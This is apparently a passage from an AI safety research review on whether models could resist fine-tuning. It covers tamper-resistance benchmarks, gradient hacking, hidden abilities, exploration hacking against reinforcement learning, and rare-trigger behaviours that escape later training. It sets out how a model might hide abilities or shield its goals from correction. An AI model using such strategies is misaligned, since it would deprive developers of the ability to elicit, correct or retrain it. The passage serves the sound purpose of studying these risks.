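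Independent tests of a method tend to be less favourable than its developers' own. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers find resistance to several hundred at best. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues attacked 21 models in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. For every model, including five with added defences, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 while taking no more than a tenth off the model's score on a test of general ability.

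Defences can overfit to the attack used to build them. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four such defences, mainly on image models. Simple changes to the expected attack greatly weakened the protection, and in many cases the protected model learned the harmful task nearly as well as an unprotected one.

### If developers struggle, would a model?

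*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, the 2026 post from the previous section, argues from this record that a model would find it even harder than developers do to make its weights resist fine-tuning. The post's main evidence is TAR, which searches directly for resistant weights. Several hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo TAR's results, so the post infers that either no resistant weights exist or TAR can't find them.

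The argument depends on whether TAR searches well. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) suggests it doesn't. Its method, PATCHER, simulates hundreds of steps of harmful fine-tuning and records how far the weights move. It then trains the model to behave safely even after that displacement, reusing the same displacement for many updates to save computation.

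The researchers tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning all its weights for 2,000 steps on a mixture of harmful and mathematical examples. Afterwards, the PATCHER model complied with 18.2% of harmful requests on one benchmark, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training and 91.2% for TAR. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training, so it can't serve as an upper bound on what developers can do. PATCHER isn't a firm bound either, because its compliance rate was 71.4% when the attack used a different harmful dataset, close to the 76.1% for ordinary safety training.

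PATCHER also shows that a behaviour can persist while the weights that produce it change. A model might need only this weaker kind of resistance to preserve a goal. But PATCHER produces this resistance by repeatedly attacking the model and correcting the result, and a model in an ordinary training run has no obvious way to do the same.

SpecDef weakens the first of the post's two possibilities, since it provides weights that resist ordinary fine-tuning. But its designers calculated those weights directly, which doesn't show that training would find them. It is even weaker evidence about a model that can't edit its own weights.

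A model hiding an ability has an easier task in some respects than a tamper-resistant model, which has to withstand many possible attackers and remain useful. The hiding model has to withstand only the fine-tuning that its developers run. Li and colleagues' results suggest that resisting one expected procedure is much easier than resisting all of them. A model that could predict the procedure might therefore do better than the general record implies. Developers can respond with little effort by varying the data and the learning rate.

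Training may also bring out a hidden ability more easily than it teaches a missing one. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, a model whose biology knowledge had supposedly been removed scored only 20% at first, but passed 60% after about 23 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. An ordinary Llama model, which started at 48%, took 20 steps. The knowledge was apparently still there, and a little training brought it back. The same would apply to a model concealing what it knows.

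### Resistance from earlier in training

The post concedes that a model might develop its own goals before developers apply such defences. Several results suggest that timing matters. *Deep Ignorance* outlasted the other earlier methods in the comparison above, and *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that showing a model the relevant data early helps.

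*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) finds that adding safety data earlier isn't always better. With standard sampling, models were most robust to later harmless fine-tuning when the data entered after 20% or 60% of pretraining. With SafeBeam, a different way of selecting outputs, including the data from the start worked best.

Developers are also trying to suppress knowledge during pretraining. *DETER* (2026) does this so that teaching the model a chosen subject later would take more fine-tuning. It measures success by how much fine-tuning the model needs to match one trained on unfiltered data, and tunes the attacker's learning rate so that a poor choice doesn't make the defence look stronger than it is.

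These methods weaken the post's argument as a claim about every stage of training, but they aren't examples of self-shielding. Filtering makes a model ignorant, and the post points out that removing data isn't a plausible way for a model with hidden goals to arise. The other results concern safe behaviour that developers chose to teach. They make it more plausible that something learned early could survive later fine-tuning, but this could happen without a protective mechanism or any intent on the model's part.

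### Does the argument extend to reinforcement learning?

The post's conclusion applies only to supervised fine-tuning, where developers supply the correct answers. This case matters because some safety arguments use supervised fine-tuning to set an upper bound on what a model can do. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so if it never tries a successful approach, training has nothing to reinforce, even if the weights could easily produce one.

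In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to resist reinforcement learning. The models did resist it, but supervised fine-tuning quickly restored the suppressed abilities. Because the researchers trained the models to resist, the experiment doesn't show that a model would develop this strategy on its own.

Commenters on the post disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning can always reverse what came before. One argues that SGD roughly approximates Bayesian learning, in which suitable evidence can reverse any earlier change, and that a model can't affect the evidence in supervised fine-tuning. Another doubts this, because momentum training loses information as it settles, and asks how to make a network unlearn modular addition after grokking it. Varma and colleagues made grokked networks return to memorising, which partly answers the question but doesn't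 show that every learned behaviour is reversible.

The first commenter also raises a harder case, in which a model could use reinforcement learning to acquire a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger, such as a particular phrase. Later fine-tuning would give the parameters behind that behaviour no gradient unless the data included the trigger. The developers would first have to find the trigger, perhaps in the logs of the earlier training.
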